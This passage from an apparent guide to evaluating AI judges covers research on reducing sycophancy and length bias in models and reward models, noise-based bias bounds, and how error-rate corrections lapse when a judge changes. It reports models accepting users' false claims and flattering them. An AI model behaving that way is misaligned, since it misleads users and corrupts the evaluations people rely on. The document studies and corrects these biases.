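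A model can learn to resist false claims without rejecting true ones. Beigi and colleagues' own method rewards each step of reasoning that makes the model more certain of the right answer. With this training, Qwen2.5 accepted 80% of correct suggestions. It also correctly answered 50% of questions that contained a user's false claim, compared with 22% after training to disagree. The model became better at telling true claims from false ones, whereas training to disagree seems mostly to have made it less willing to accept any claim.

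*One Bias After Another* tried editing models directly. It studied reward models, which score answers while another model is being trained. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers that agreed with the user and over answers that didn't. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents agreement. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each activation h that lay along that direction:

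h′ = h − (p · h) × p

They tested five reward models on four sets of questions. Removing the direction made a model less likely to switch from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 17 of the 20 combinations. But in 18 of the 20, it also reduced useful agreement by making the model less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the user's right one. On one set, the share of users' wrong answers that Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted fell from 37% to 16%, while the share of their right answers it accepted fell from 57% to 17%.

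Length bias was easier to remove, even in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where training against it had left a bias toward short answers. The model preferred a right answer to a wrong one 81% of the time if the right answer was concise, but only 56% of the time if it was wordy. Removing the length direction raised the rate for wordy right answers to 76% and barely changed the rate for concise ones, which was now 82%.

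The older model DeBERTa had the opposite bias, with 50% accuracy on concise right answers and 84% on wordy ones. After the edit, it scored 46% and 47%, about the same as guessing. Its high score on wordy answers had come from their length, and it had almost no ability to recognize a correct solution.

### Limiting a bias's influence with noise

A tester can also leave the judge unchanged and limit how much a bias can move its scores. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, describe a way to do this without human labels. Suppose that D is a batch of answers and D′ is the same batch after an irrelevant change to one answer, such as new formatting. If M(D) is the list of final scores for D, the method aims for:

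P(distance between M(D) and M(D′) > τ) ≤ δ

Here τ is the largest acceptable change in the scores, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

The tester first scores the original batch and many altered copies, then calculates the typical change in the scores, Δ (its root mean square). The next step shrinks all the scores toward a central value, multiplying their distances from it by a factor α. The last step adds random noise from a normal curve. The guarantee requires that:

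τ > α × Δ × √(2/δ)

With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, α × Δ must be below about 0.035. If the typical change, Δ, is 0.1, the tester must shrink the scores to about 35% of their original spread.

The noise makes it harder to mistake a tiny difference in scores for a real difference in quality. But the formula for the noise gives only a maximum, and Feuer and colleagues note that less noise gives more useful scores. The shrinking, not the noise, reduces the effect of the bias, and it reduces real differences in quality by the same factor. If formatting puts the worse of two answers ahead by 1 point, shrinking the scores to 35% of their original size still leaves it ahead by 0.35 points.

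Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult questions. The new rankings had a correlation of between 61% and 99% with the original ones. A high correlation means the method preserved most of the original ranking, including any part that came from bias. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the resulting scores are accurate, and the guarantee covers an unmeasured bias only if that bias is no larger than the measured ones. Still, unlike an instruction or retraining, the method does not tend to reverse a bias.

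### Old bounds and corrections lapse

When a judge changes, its measured error rates no longer apply, and neither do the bounds and corrections based on them. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier examples gets a new prompt, and its q1 falls from 96% to 80% while its q0 rises from 25% to 75%. J then rises from 0.21 to 0.55.

If 80% of items are good, the new judge passes 69%. The new break-even rate is 55.6%, so 69% is a lower bound on the true rate. Someone who still uses the old break-even rate of 94.9% would mistake it for an upper bound.

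The weight given to a single verdict also has to change. A pass now favors "good" by 3.2 to 1, up from 1.28 to 1, and a fail favors "bad" by 3.75 to 1, down from 6.25 to 1. The table shows the probability that an item is good after each verdict, if the probability was 50% beforehand.

| | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| With the old error rates | 56% | 14% |
| With the new error rates | 76% | 21% |

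The old rates make the estimate too low after either verdict. The new judge passes 52.5% of these items, so using the old rates would give an average estimate of 36%, although half of the items are good.

Measuring the new error rates usually costs much less than measuring the old ones. The human labels describe the items, so they still apply after the judge changes, and the tester can rerun the judge on the same calibration set and pay only for the new verdicts. But if developers used those items to choose or adjust the new prompt, the judge may do better on them than on other items, and the tester needs human labels on new items.

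The new test should put the cue on both good and bad items and check for biases that the change wasn't meant to fix.

### Correcting the same bias twice

A smaller change to the judge can be more dangerous because the old correction may still give a believable answer. Suppose the new prompt changes the lenient judge's q1 to 93% and its q0 to 60%. If 80% of items are good, the judge passes 82.4%, which is only 2.4 points too high. Applying the old correction gives:

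(0.824 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 35%

The prompt had already removed much of the judge's leniency, but the correction still subtracts the full original amount. With the new error rates, the same formula gives the true rate of 80%. In the previous example, where the judge passed 69%, the old correction would have given −29%, which is impossible, so the tester could at least tell that something was wrong.

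Double correction can also happen without a formula. AllenAI-Llama-8B already penalizes wordy answers, but someone who has heard that AI judges favor long answers might still discount the high scores it gives to wordy ones, which would make the error worse.

When several people correct for the same bias, each can easily miss the earlier corrections. A provider may train a model to flatter less, a developer may add a warning about flattery to the prompt, and a reader may then discount any praise that remains. Each step might be sensible by itself, but together they can overcorrect. After Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it leaned against the user on average. A verdict for the user then generally deserved extra weight, so a reader who discounted it would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

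People can't reliably avoid this by trying to imagine how they would judge the item without the biasing information. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one would have known before learning a fact. People correct too little for the fact even when researchers tell them to set it aside or reward them for doing so.

People can also correct too much. Christian and Mazor point out that because people can't forget what they know, they have to offset whatever bias they believe they have. If that belief is wrong, the adjustment will be the wrong size. For example, if a reader thinks a judge adds 15 points to every score but it adds only 5, subtracting 15 makes the estimate 10 points too low.

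Readers can partly blind themselves to the verdict by writing down their own estimate before they see it. They can then use the error rates measured on the current version of the judge to decide how much the verdict should change their estimate.
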